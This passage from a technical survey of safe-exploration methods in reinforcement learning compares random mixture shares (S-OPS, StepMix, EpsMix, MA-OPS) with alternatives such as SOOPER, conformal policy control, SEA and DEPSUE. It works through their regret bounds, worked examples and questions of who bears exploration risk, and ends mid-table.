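and the candidate otherwise. The rule follows from the weighted average for episode mixtures. If the service runs the baseline with probability p, its expected cost is at most pb + (1 − p)w. Setting this equal to c and solving for p gives the formula. If w is no greater than c, the candidate can run every time.

Suppose the service measures distress from 0 to 1 per exercise, so that the total for a visit can reach 10. The limit is c = 2, and the baseline's total is b = 1.

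| Upper bound on the candidate's cost, w | Probability of the baseline | Exploration share, α |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no data) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the bound on the expected cost of a visit is exactly 2. When there are several kinds of cost, S-OPS calculates the probability for each and uses the largest. The first row is the fixed share that a cautious developer would choose by assuming the worst case. S-OPS never explores less than this, because no bound can be higher than the largest possible cost. If its assumptions hold, S-OPS also keeps the expected cost within the same limit.

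S-OPS looks for a good candidate among all policies that would meet the cost limit under the most favourable costs consistent with the data. It then computes the share, w, from the least favourable costs and transitions consistent with the data. A promising but uncertain policy therefore gets some visits, which supply data that can lower w.

The bound falls slowly. After n observations of an action in a given state, Stradi and colleagues allow for an error of √(4 × log factor / n) in its estimated cost, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the developers describe each learner by one of five levels, which gives 50 combinations of level and step, and there are two types of exercise. For 10,000 visits and a confidence parameter of 0.05, the log factor is about 17. With fewer than 68 observations, the error allowance is therefore still 1, and S-OPS has no useful information about the action's cost.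 With 1,000 observations of each type of exercise in every combination, the allowance is 0.26 per exercise, or 2.6 per visit, so a candidate whose estimated cost is 1 still has w of at least 3.6.

The rule also depends on costs staying the same over time. Stradi and colleagues let rewards change arbitrarily between episodes but assume that costs always come from one fixed distribution. Suppose S-OPS has reached w = 3 and a share of 0.5 when a new group of learners arrives, for whom the listening course costs 7. The expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4, twice the limit. The fixed share of 0.11 would have kept the expected cost within the limit of 2, provided the baseline's cost had not changed. An adaptive share explores more because it relies on old data, and that reliance is a disadvantage in a service whose users change.

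S-OPS recalculates the share after every episode, but the language service can change its policy only once per 10,000 visits. The developers could compute w from earlier data and keep the candidate and the share fixed throughout the next deployment. Each visit's expected cost, calculated before a policy is drawn, would still be within the limit, but learning would be slower and the published regret bounds would no longer apply.

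Some of the evidence can come from a simulator instead of the deployed system. The algorithm in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (January 2026) first trains on many simulated versions of a task, where breaking a limit harms nobody. It learns a set of policies, each close to the best for some version, and one policy that is safe in every version. In the real task, it starts with the safe policy and gradually gives weight to the others. The number of real trials it needs depends on how varied the simulated tasks are, rather than on the number of states and actions, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. In a simulated gridworld, the algorithm stayed safe and learned faster than methods without this preparation.

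That advantage depends on the real task resembling the simulated ones. The developers of the language service would need to simulate a range of learners that included the real ones, and they would need a single policy that was safe for every learner in that range.

### StepMix and EpsMix

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a floor on the return. They propose two algorithms, named after the two kinds of mixture. Both first build an optimistic policy, which chooses the actions with the highest upper bounds on future reward. Both also compute lower bounds on the returns of the policies they might run.

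EpsMix uses an episode mixture. If the lower bound for the optimistic policy reaches J_min, that policy runs alone. If only the baseline's lower bound does, EpsMix draws between them with

α = [lower bound for baseline − J_min] / [lower bound for baseline − lower bound for optimistic policy].

If neither bound reaches J_min, EpsMix runs the baseline. This happens at the start because EpsMix, unlike S-OPS, doesn't require the baseline's performance to be known in advance. It assumes only that the baseline is safe, so it has to collect data before it can estimate how much exploration is safe.

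StepMix uses H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, so candidate 0 is the optimistic policy and candidate H (candidate 10 in the language service) is the baseline. StepMix finds the smallest h whose lower bound reaches J_min and mixes that candidate with candidate h − 1, which starts exploring one step earlier.

For example, suppose J_min is 7.6 and the lower bound is 7.7 for candidate 8, 7.3 for candidate 7, and lower still for every candidate that switches earlier. StepMix gives candidate 7 a weight of (7.7 − 7.6)/(7.7 − 7.3) = 0.25. A learner's first seven exercises then come from the baseline. The eighth comes from the optimistic policy with probability 0.25 and from the baseline otherwise, and the last two come from the optimistic policy. As the bounds improve, exploration starts earlier in the visit.

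This avoids the main weakness of an ordinary step mixture, which is that an exploratory draw at any point can disrupt everything after it. Candidates 7 and 8 differ only at the eighth exercise, so drawing between them at that exercise is equivalent to drawing before the visit. The return is again an exact weighted average, and StepMix can calculate the weight directly. But this order of exploration is awkward for the course of ten listening exercises, because the service would first learn how listening works at the end of a visit, and would learn about the full course only when StepMix could move the switch to the beginning.

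EpsMix, like any episode mixture, may draw a policy whose return is below the floor. StepMix has a milder form of this problem. In the example, a quarter of visits effectively follow candidate 7, for which the data guarantee a return of only at least 7.3, whereas an EpsMix visit might follow an optimistic policy whose lower bound is 0.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithms in small simulations. The main one has five states, five actions and three steps per episode, with random rewards and transitions. They ran each algorithm ten times. StepMix and EpsMix followed the baseline at first, then moved away from it and reached the best policy without violating the floor, EpsMix slightly faster than StepMix. An algorithm without the safety requirement also reached the best policy but violated the floor in early episodes. A stricter floor delayed both safe algorithms, and a better baseline helped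 them.

Li and colleagues also tested the case where developers have only logs from a safe policy and must learn the baseline from them. With 5,000 or 8,000 logged episodes, performance changed little. In their theory, the number of logged episodes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes needed.

Another simulation, with four states and two actions, compared the mixtures with two algorithms that don't randomise between a baseline and a candidate. DOPE (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) and the earlier OptPess-LP both search for a policy that looks good under optimistic assumptions and remains safe under pessimistic ones. None of the four algorithms violated the floor over ten runs. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never left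 the baseline, so its regret kept growing at a constant rate. In Bura and colleagues' own tests, OptPess-LP had also followed the baseline for long periods because its caution discouraged exploration.

The comparison somewhat favours the mixtures, because DOPE and OptPess-LP can handle limits on any cost, while StepMix and EpsMix can only enforce a minimum on the reward they are trying to maximise. Li and colleagues defined cost as one minus reward so that they could compare all four on the same problem.

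### What a thin safety margin costs

The same difference explains why StepMix and EpsMix have better regret bounds. The best policy earns at least as much as the baseline, so its reward exceeds the floor by a margin. Once the algorithm has enough data to show that its optimistic policy also exceeds the floor, it stops mixing. Safety therefore adds a one-off term to the regret, while the main term, √(H³SAK), is the same as without a floor. A limit on a separate cost, such as distress, has no such connection with reward. The best permitted policy may be exactly at the limit, in which case the system has to guard against a small violation for as long as it runs.

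Li and colleagues say that their one-off term matches the lower bound of Yang and colleagues up to a constant. This holds only if the margin, d, is not small compared with the baseline's shortfall, Δ. The part of their term that depends most strongly on the margin is Δ/d², which is 1 + Δ/d times the corresponding part of the lower bound, Δ/[d(d + Δ)]. If the baseline is 1 point short of the best return, this factor is 3.5 for a margin of 0.4 and 11 for a margin of 0.1.

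These bounds also grow with the number of states, which makes them impractical when the state includes a learner's whole record. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, study linear models, in which a fixed list of features determines rewards and transitions. Their regret bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, and their algorithm keeps every episode within the safety limit. An earlier algorithm for linear models still allowed violations, and its computing time grew like Kᴴ for K visits of H exercises each, which is 10⁴⁰ when K is 10,000 and H is 10.

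Kitamura and colleagues do not use a random share. In the single-step version of their method, the system runs the known safe policy only while the uncertainty about that policy's safety is more than half its safety margin. The number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with K. Afterwards, the system chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those that are safe under a pessimistic estimate. A mixture appears only in the proof that at least one policy always passes this safety test. It has the familiar form, with a larger share when the margin is large compared with the uncertainty.

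For limits on a separate cost, a factor that depends on the margin usually multiplies the whole regret bound. Stradi and colleagues' original bound for S-OPS grows like √K/d² when the margin d is below 1, so halving the margin can quadruple the regret that the bound permits. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi proved a bound of order √K/d for the same algorithm. The earlier proof counted the full uncertainty about a candidate, even in episodes when the candidate was unlikely to run. Zuo and Stradi weight that uncertainty by the probability that the candidate runs.

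They also changed the algorithm. The margin d of the policy in service may be much smaller than D, the largest margin any policy can achieve. Suppose the distress limit is 2, the baseline has a cost of 1.9, and the lowest cost of any policy is 1. Then d = 0.1 and D = 1. With this baseline, a candidate whose cost bound is 5 can have a share of at most 0.1/3.1, or about 3 per cent. With a baseline whose cost is 1.5, the share could be as high as 0.5/3.5, or about 14 per cent.

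Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore looks for a safer baseline before it tries to earn more reward:

1. From the data so far, calculate an optimistic estimate of D and find the policy that appears to achieve it.
2. Calculate a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin.
3. Stop if the current baseline's margin, or the pessimistic estimate for the new policy, is at least half the optimistic estimate of D. Keep whichever policy passed the test as the baseline.
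4. Otherwise, run an episode mixture of the new policy and the original baseline, with S-OPS's rule for the share. Repeat from step 1 whenever the draw has selected the new policy and produced new data.

After the search, MA-OPS runs S-OPS with the baseline it found. With high probability, that baseline has a margin of at least D/2, and every episode stays within the cost limits, including those during the search. The regret bound is of order √K/D + 1/(dD), so the original baseline's thin margin, d, affects only the second term, which does not grow with the number of episodes, K.

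The table shows how the bounds depend on the number of episodes and the margins. It assumes margins below 1 and leaves out constants, logarithms, and the effects of the horizon and the numbers of states, actions or features.

| Algorithm and source | Safety requirement | Growing term | One-off term |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepMix and EpsMix, Li and colleagues | floor on return | √K | 1/d² |
| DOPE, Bura and colleagues | limit on cost | √K/d | not given |
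| Linear models, Kitamura and colleagues | limit on a separate measure | √K/d | 1/d² |
| S-OPS, Stradi and colleagues | limit on cost | √K/d² | none |
| S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi | limit on cost | √K/d | 1/d |
| MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi | limit on cost | √K/D | 1/(dD) |

For d = 0.1, D = 1 and K = 10,000, the original S-OPS expression is 10,000, the growing term in the improved S-OPS expression is 1,000, and the MA-OPS expression is 110. These figures compare only the effects of the margins and do not predict lost reward.

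Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on the MA-OPS expression by more than logarithmic factors. Their argument for the one-off term uses two actions with good rewards, one safe and one that may exceed the limit. The learner doesn't know which is which, so a policy that is safe in both cases can give the two actions a combined probability of only about d/D. Telling the cases apart takes about 1/D² observations. At d/D observations per episode, that requires about 1/(dD) episodes, and the learner loses a roughly constant amount of reward in each.

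The growing term arises when an action's cost could be either exactly at the limit or about 1/√K above it. To be safe in the second case, the learner must choose less rewarding actions with probability about 1/(D√K). K episodes are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably, so the learner must do this throughout and loses about √K/D in total reward.

All these algorithms for cost limits need a policy that is safe from the first episode. For systems without one, Stradi and colleagues propose CV-OPS, which finds a safe policy by trial and error and then runs S-OPS. It breaks the limits during the search, but the total violation stays below a constant however long the system runs. That constant is of order 1/D⁴, where D is the largest possible margin, so halving D can multiply it by 16. A service that already has an acceptable baseline avoids these violations.

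The bounds describe how regret grows in the long run, and they can be uninformative at the scale of a particular service. The language service has five learner levels, two types of exercise, a baseline 1 point short of the best return, and a safety margin of 0.4. With every hidden constant and logarithm set to 1, StepMix's bound is 100√K plus a one-off 237,500 points. Staying with the baseline loses K points over K visits, so the bound guarantees less regret than staying with the baseline only after about 290,000 visits, or 29 deployments. For MA-OPS with d = 0.1 and D = 1, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 5 million visits for the search alone.

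Actual performance may be much better than the regret bounds, because they cover the worst problem of a given size. There is little experimental evidence of how much better. Li and colleagues' simulations have at most five states, and both Stradi and colleagues and Zuo and Stradi support their algorithms with proofs. Developers can use the rule (w − c)/(w − b) without relying on the regret bounds if they know the baseline's cost and have a trustworthy upper bound on the candidate's cost.

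## The case for safeguards and prior tests instead of a random share

Fixed and adaptive shares both limit the average loss across episodes, but not what happens to a person whose episode is randomly assigned to exploration. Critics of mixtures object that in some services, what happens to that person matters more than the average.

### Twenty cases in a million

Suppose a service that recommends doses of a medicine handles a million episodes with α = 0.02, so about 20,000 of them follow the exploration policy. If one exploratory episode in a thousand causes severe harm, the expected number of severely harmed patients is 20. If each of those episodes earns 0 points instead of 8, the return falls by 0.02 × 0.001 × 8 = 0.00016 points, which nobody would notice, and the mixture's guarantee still holds.

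A smaller share slows the harm but doesn't reduce the harm per exploratory episode. With α = 0.001, a million episodes include only 1,000 exploratory ones, with one expected severe case. Collecting 20,000 exploratory episodes would take 20 million episodes in total, with 20 expected cases again. Developers can reduce the total by stopping early. If they review the records after every 10,000 episodes and end exploration once they find a severe case, they should expect about 1.1 cases. This works only if the harm appears quickly and somebody traces it to the exploration policy.

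Li and colleagues concede that the policy EpsMix selects for an episode may have an expected return below the floor, which is a milder version of the problem. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates the general point with a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. An episode mixture would produce this pattern if α were 0.1, the baseline had no cost and the exploration policy always had a cost of 100.

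Tetteh and Fleming also tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average cost across all episodes. The exception was CPO on one task, where its average cost was 19 but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It earned only about a ninth as much reward as the best algorithms.

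Even this measure can miss rare harm. If the exploration policy in the illustration had a share of 0.02, the worst tenth of episodes would be made up of the 2 per cent of all episodes with a cost of 100 and another 8 per cent with no cost, so their average cost would be 20, within the limit. To detect the 20 harmed patients in a million, developers would have to look at the worst 0.002 per cent of episodes or count severe cases.

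Supporters of a random share reply that the average across episodes is the right measure when losses are small and recoverable. A language learner who gets a poor set of exercises loses ten minutes and can make up for it on the next visit. A service that had to rule out severe harm in every episode could also never try an action with unknown effects. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that severe harm occurs in fewer than one in a thousand exploratory episodes takes about 3,000 such episodes with no severe harm.

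The disagreement is therefore mainly about which losses can be offset by other people's gains. Slightly better exercises for thousands of learners can reasonably outweigh a few wasted visits. But a guarantee about the average return is too weak for a service that sets doses, because slightly better doses for thousands of patients don't make up for a death in the same way.

Most of the alternatives also limit an expectation, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard constraint in the field, so adopting one doesn't rule out bad episodes. They can still make those episodes rarer or milder, because they use information that a random draw doesn't.

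### Falling back to the baseline within an episode

A random draw takes no account of how an episode is going. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace it with a check before every action. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a conservative baseline, which developers can train on old data or in a simulator. It also learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. SOOPER takes an exploratory action only if

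cost so far + pessimistic cost of this action and of following the baseline afterwards < limit.

Otherwise, it takes the baseline's action.

Suppose the language service limits distress to 2 per visit, and each reading exercise adds 0.1. After four exercises, a learner's distress is 0.7. The pessimistic estimate for a listening exercise is 0.6, and five reading exercises would then add 0.5. The sum is 1.8, so SOOPER gives the listening exercise. If it causes distress of 0.5, the total rises to 1.2. A second listening exercise followed by four reading exercises would bring the sum to 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.2, so the learner gets a reading exercise instead. (The published rule also gives later costs less weight.)

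SOOPER trains its exploration policy inside the learned model, where mistakes harm nobody. A simulated episode ends whenever the check would have switched to the baseline, and the policy receives a low estimate of what the baseline would have earned from that point. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for uncertain actions makes it optimistic, so real episodes provide data where the model is weakest.

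Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the average regret per episode tends to zero. The actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit by chance. If the first listening exercise had caused distress of 1, the learner would have finished the visit at 0.7 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.2, even if every later exercise had been a reading exercise. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

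The proof requires random disturbances of a known form, and dynamics, rewards and costs that change smoothly at known maximum rates. The model's uncertainty estimates must include the true values, and the baseline must meet the limit under every model consistent with the developers' initial knowledge. These conditions are easier to defend for a vehicle than for a language learner. The reading-only baseline's logs also contain no data on learners who have just done a listening exercise. Unless the model can infer how they respond from similar cases, its pessimistic estimate will be high and SOOPER will never give the first listening exercise.

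In five simulated control tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the baseline under slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and did at least as well as any competing algorithm that also stayed within it. They generally estimated costs by averaging 128 runs, so individual runs could have exceeded the limit. They also tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the baseline's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit during learning. This is useful evidence that the method works outside a simulator, although the practical version uses neural networks, for which the assumptions behind the proof may not hold.

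Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to protecting each individual. They object that a cumulative budget lets an algorithm spend all its credit on one episode, which may be a patient or a student. Their rule gives every episode its own budget, η:

Σ max{ V(s) − Q(s, a), 0 } ≤ η.

Here V(s) is the expected reward from state s if the baseline acts from then on, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the system takes action a and then returns to the baseline. The sum covers the episode so far and must stay within η at every step. Negative terms count as 0, so a good action can't offset an earlier bad one. After each episode, the algorithm also relearns the baseline from all available data, using pessimistic estimates, so withholding a treatment counts as a loss once the data show that it works well.

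An optimistic policy explores until a cautious estimate of the total loss exceeds η/2, and then the system switches to the baseline. The other half of the budget η covers the action that crossed the threshold. Suppose η is 1 and each listening exercise could lose up to 0.3 points. After two of them the estimate is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the learner gets reading exercises for the rest of the visit.

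If exploration always started at the beginning of an episode, the algorithm would learn little about situations that arise only near the end. Xu and colleagues therefore record the state in which the baseline took over. In later episodes, the baseline acts until it reaches that state again, and exploration resumes from there. The algorithm joins these pieces of exploration until they contain as many steps as one complete exploratory episode.

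This requires two strong assumptions. First, every policy must be able to reach any state from any other within half an episode on average. The language service violates this assumption if the state includes the exercises done so far, because a baseline that gives only reading exercises never produces a learner who has just done two listening exercises. Second, no single action may lose more than η/2. The method therefore protects people from a build-up of moderate losses, but it assumes that no single untested dose causes severe harm.

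Xu and colleagues describe the increase in regret from this protection as negligible, because the factor that multiplies regret doesn't grow with the number of episodes. That factor can still be very large in their bound. It is about 3,000 for ten steps, five states, η = 1 and 10,000 episodes.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Xu and colleagues used hospital data to simulate treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their algorithm learned about as fast as ordinary optimistic exploration and an algorithm with a cumulative budget. It stayed within its own budget most of the time, while the other two exceeded that budget much more often.

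In simulated HIV treatment, a neural-network version also greatly reduced violations, but the gain from exploring was small. Its best return was 3.84 million on the simulation's scale, compared with 3.75 million for a method that relied on conservative estimates. It did slightly worse than that method with one of the three budgets tested.

### Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

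The two methods above intervene during an episode. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust the policy beforehand, using outcomes recorded under a safe policy. They multiply the safe policy's probability for each action by a cap, κ, and compare the result with the new policy's probability. The deployed policy uses the smaller number, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

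π_deployed(a | s) ∝ min{ π_new(a | s), κ × π_safe(a | s) }.

Suppose the safe policy gives listening exercises 10 per cent of the time and the new policy would give them 80 per cent, with reading exercises making up the rest. With κ = 0.2, the service follows the safe policy. With κ = 2, the values for reading and listening are both 0.2 before rescaling, so the service gives the two equally often. With κ = 8, the service follows the new policy without restriction.

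The method sets κ from the data. Suppose a "violation" is an exercise after which the learner reports distress, and the developers accept a rate of 10 per cent. Under the safe policy, 900 reading exercises led to 9 violations and 100 listening exercises led to 20. For each value of κ, the method reweights these outcomes to match the policy that the cap would produce. As a precaution, it then adds an imaginary violation with the largest weight a new case could have. It starts with the safest cap and raises κ until any further increase would push the estimated rate above 10 per cent. Here it stops at about 1.65, which means giving listening exercises 45 per cent of the time. Without the imaginary violation, that share would be 47 per cent.

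Prinster and colleagues' procedure stops at the first cap that fails, even if a larger one would pass. If developers instead estimated the risk of many policies and picked the boldest one that appeared safe, they would tend to pick one whose risk they had underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues prove that, with their procedure, the expected loss is at most the chosen tolerance plus a term that depends on how much replacing one observation could change κ. The exact weights require too much computation after several rounds of learning, so their implementation approximates them.

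This guarantee is again an average over users and possible sets of data. Prinster and colleagues say that it is suited to judging whether a policy is safe for a population and is less informative about a particular action for a particular person. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of users stays the same.

For the language service, a more immediate obstacle is that the safe policy gives some exercises zero probability. If the baseline never gives listening exercises, κ × 0 is 0 for any κ, so the deployed policy never gives them either. Developers could avoid this by using a small step mixture as the safe policy, if the mixture's own risk was acceptable. The method could then use the resulting data to decide how much more listening to allow.

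Prinster and colleagues tested the cap in several settings. In one, an algorithm chose which records in three datasets to learn from. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the cap kept violations at the target while the prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without a cap. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic version of a molecular design problem. Without a cap, over 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances above 60 per cent slightly improved the final results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

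A related experiment used the same calibration idea to filter claims that a language model had already written in answer to medical questions, and kept the proportion of false claims at or below the target. These tests show that the calibration can work on data, but none of them exposed a user to harm. The violations were unusable records or sequences, or false claims in stored answers.

### Testing a policy before release

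Developers can also require a new policy to pass a test before it serves anyone. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose such a procedure for services like search engines, where each decision stands alone. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm, or SEA, repeats these steps:

1. Run the deployed policy and record each action, its probability and its reward.
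2. Use the log to improve a new policy that isn't yet in service.
3. Estimate both policies' average rewards by inverse propensity weighting, with confidence bounds.
4. Deploy the new policy if its lower bound is at least as high as the deployed policy's upper bound.

A policy released in this way can choose actions that its predecessor rarely took, so each release also provides new information.

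The smaller the improvement, the longer the test takes. Suppose the current policy gives listening exercises 5 per cent of the time, and learners complete 60 per cent of reading exercises. A policy that always gives listening exercises typically passes SEA's test after about 7,000 decisions if learners complete 80 per cent of those exercises, but after about 67,000 if they complete 65 per cent.

Jagerman and colleagues set each bound's failure probability at 5 per cent, which gives at least a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a bad deployment at any given time. The guarantee doesn't cover the whole life of the service. The argument also has a gap, because SEA trains and evaluates the new policy on the same log. Kiyohara and colleagues use a similar bound but split their data in two, because the bound applies only when the policy doesn't depend on the data used to evaluate it.

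SEA nevertheless never deployed a worse policy when Jagerman and colleagues ran it on three text classification datasets and three document ranking datasets. When simulated users clicked almost at random, it didn't release a new ranking policy on any of the three ranking datasets. This prevented harm on one dataset, where an unrestricted online method fell below the baseline. On the other two, it only prevented progress, because online methods improved without causing harm. A version of SEA that compared estimates without confidence bounds was also safe in every experiment and often earned more reward. The bounds may matter more in services where a bad release is more likely than in these experiments.

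SEA doesn't remove the need for random exploration either. In the classification experiments, an ε-greedy policy collected the first data, so a small share of random actions had already supplied examples of every action. Jagerman and colleagues acknowledge that SEA can't guarantee any exploration beyond the initially deployed policy.

Kiyohara and colleagues try to overcome this caution by spreading exploration over several deployments. In the film recommender described earlier, their safety-constrained algorithm barely recommended new films. Their second method, DEPSUE, relaxes the test when earlier deployments have done better than required. If C is the minimum value per deployment, the policy for deployment k must satisfy

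lower bound for policy k + measured values of the k − 1 earlier deployments > k × C.

Suppose C is 7.6 points per visit and the first deployment earned 8.3. The lower bound for the second policy then has to exceed only 2 × 7.6 − 8.3 = 6.9. Because the requirement applies to the total across both deployments, the second group of users may get a policy that earns less than 7.6 because the first group did well.

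Kiyohara and colleagues compared DEPSUE with a mixture. They built a recommendation problem from a collection of labelled documents, with 8,000 labels that the existing policy could choose and about 2,000 new ones. The mixture followed the existing policy 95 per cent of the time and otherwise chose a new label at random. Each episode had one step, so an episode mixture and a step mixture were the same. Both methods were required to keep at least 95 per cent of the existing policy's value, which the mixture does by construction. The table gives the results over 30 runs, with five deployments for DEPSUE.

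| Existing policy | Method | Value relative to existing policy | New labels chosen | Runs below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Mixture | 0.992 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Poor | DEPSUE | 1.032 | 10.8% | 0 |
| Medium | Mixture | 0.984 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Medium | DEPSUE | 1.010 | 6.7% | 0 |
| Near-optimal | Mixture | 0.978 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Near-optimal | DEPSUE | 0.968 | 2.4% | 2 |

DEPSUE did better when the existing policy left room for improvement, because improving on that policy gave it a margin it could use to try new labels. When the existing policy was near-optimal, the mixture had a higher value, explored about twice as much and never fell below the minimum. DEPSUE's two failures were within the rate its test allowed. Kiyohara and colleagues conclude that adaptive control is the key to efficient safe exploration, but their results support this only for the poor and medium policies. The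 comparison was also somewhat unfair to mixtures, because the one tested kept the same baseline throughout. A mixture that improved its safe part between deployments might have done better.

### Who carries the risk

Exploration produces information that mostly benefits later users. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a burden that future users impose on the current one. How a service explores therefore determines both the size of this burden and which users bear it.

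A random mixture gives every visit the same chance of exploration, but the consequences may differ between users. A learner with hearing loss might gain nothing from a listening course that suits everyone else. If such learners account for 1 per cent of visits, the average would hardly change even if they gained nothing from any of their exploratory visits. The developers would have to examine that group separately or design the exploration policy to exclude it.

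SOOPER and the budgeted override may explore in any visit, up to a limit, so they spread the burden over nearly all users. Prinster and colleagues' cap also affects every visit, but the risk is greatest for users whose treatment changes most. SEA exposes all users to a new policy at once, but only after it passes the test. Under DEPSUE, good results for earlier users allow more risk for users in later deployments. This kind of budget looks safe in the service's total results, but the earlier users' gains don't compensate the later users.

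Algorithms that minimise total regret can also treat groups very unequally. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that any regret-optimal policy leads to the least fair division of exploration, placing exploration on the most disadvantaged groups when possible. They also derive policies that divide regret fairly with only a small increase in the total, and illustrate them with warfarin dosing for patients of different races and ages. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises the same concern about trials that adapt as results come in, and notes that most research on fair exploration has asked whether algorithms treat actions fairly rather than people.

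Tiered reinforcement learning explicitly separates the group that accepts exploration from the group that gets a pessimistic policy. Huang and colleagues argue that payment, personal motivation or free access to the service can compensate the first group.

The simplest form of the method has a single decision with several possible actions. For each action, the system computes an average reward and a margin of error from the first group's data. The first group gets the action with the highest average *plus* margin, and the second gets the action with the highest average *minus* margin. An untested action has a huge margin, so the first group tries it and the second avoids it. As the first group concentrates on the best action, that action's margin shrinks and the second group switches to it. The first group's regret keeps growing because it has to recheck inferior actions occasionally, but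 the second group skips these checks, so its regret can stay below a constant when the best action is clearly better than the others.

When no action is clearly better than the rest, this advantage disappears in the worst case, even if the first group sacrifices its own results to collect the best possible data. Finding the better of two nearly equal actions takes so long that the second group loses about as much as it would have by learning on its own.

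The main advantage of this arrangement over a random draw is consent, and an informed volunteer's consent is stronger than that of someone who uses a free service because they can't afford the paid one. The arrangement does not reduce severe harm among the people who explore. If 20,000 volunteers replaced the 20,000 randomly chosen patients and responded in the same way, the expected number of severe cases would still be 20.

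### What each alternative needs that a mixture does not

A plain episode mixture needs a random draw, an acceptable baseline and a known lowest possible reward. Each alternative requires something more.

| Method | What it limits | What it needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues | expected cost of each episode | a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and a baseline that can take over safely mid-episode |
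| Budgeted override, Xu and colleagues | expected losses added up within each episode | bounds on the baseline's value in every state, states that recur, and no single very harmful action |
| Capped departure, Prinster and colleagues | average loss across users | recorded outcomes and action probabilities for a safe policy that sometimes takes the new actions |
| SEA, Jagerman and colleagues | chance of releasing a worse policy | logged probabilities, enough data to separate the two policies, and some existing exploration |
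| DEPSUE, Kiyohara and colleagues | average value over the deployments so far | the same kind of log, several deployments, and a margin from earlier ones |
| Tiered learning, Huang and colleagues | regret of the protected group | a group that accepts the risk and responds like everyone else |

These requirements are hardest to meet when a service has never tried an action, because most of the methods need some evidence about the action or something similar. A mixture can provide that evidence, so developers who know of no severe risk could begin with a small random share and use the data to set a cap or run a prior test.

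Operators can also put a safeguard inside the exploratory share. The formula for an episode mixture holds for any exploration policy, including one that switches back to the baseline when an episode starts to go wrong. If such a fallback prevented nine out of ten severe cases in the dosing example, the floor on the return would stay the same, but the expected number of severely harmed patients would fall from 20 to 2.

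## How much data a small share of exploration costs

A fallback within the exploratory visits makes them safer but no more frequent. At α = 0.02, 49 of every 50 visits still follow the baseline and provide little data about exercises the service has never given. The main drawback is the wait for exploratory visits. Reweighting the log can also add noise, and a step mixture may almost never produce a long run of unfamiliar actions.

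### Waiting for exploratory visits

If the developers need N = 10,000 exploratory visits to judge the listening course, they will collect them with an episode mixture with α = 0.02 after about N/α = 500,000 visits in total, or 50 deployments of 10,000 visits each.

With the Mixture Policy Strategy, every deployment must collect on the order of N/α episodes. One of Huang and colleagues' exploration algorithms also needs H deployments, because it has to explore each step thoroughly before it can plan how to explore the next. With ten exercises, that means ten batches of 500,000 visits. A service with only 10,000 visits per deployment could run each mixture 50 times in a row, but that would take 500 deployments, or nearly ten years at one a week. Huang and colleagues suggest repeating mixtures this way but warn that it may be inefficient, because the policy doesn't improve during the repeats.

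As in the dosing example, a smaller share of exploration doesn't change the harm from a given number of exploratory visits, but it delays the improved policy. Suppose the baseline earns 8 points per visit, the listening course earns 3, and data from 10,000 exploratory visits eventually lead to a policy that earns 9. At α = 0.02, collecting those data also takes 490,000 baseline visits, each earning one point less than it would under the improved policy. At α = 0.2, it takes only 40,000. However, the larger share would reduce the average return during exploration from 7.9 to 7, which is below a floor of 7.6.

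The wait grows quickly as developers permit less loss. Exploration can reduce the return by at most αH, so a permitted loss of ε per visit allows a share α of about ε/H. Huang and colleagues use the same ε for the accuracy they want from the final policy, and N grows roughly as 1/ε². Dividing N by α gives a total that grows as 1/ε³. Their paper doesn't prove this last step, which is an inference from their two results. The table assumes that N is 10,000 when ε is 0.2.

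| Permitted loss and accuracy, ε | Share, α = ε/H | Exploratory visits, N | Total visits, N/α |
|---|---|---|---|
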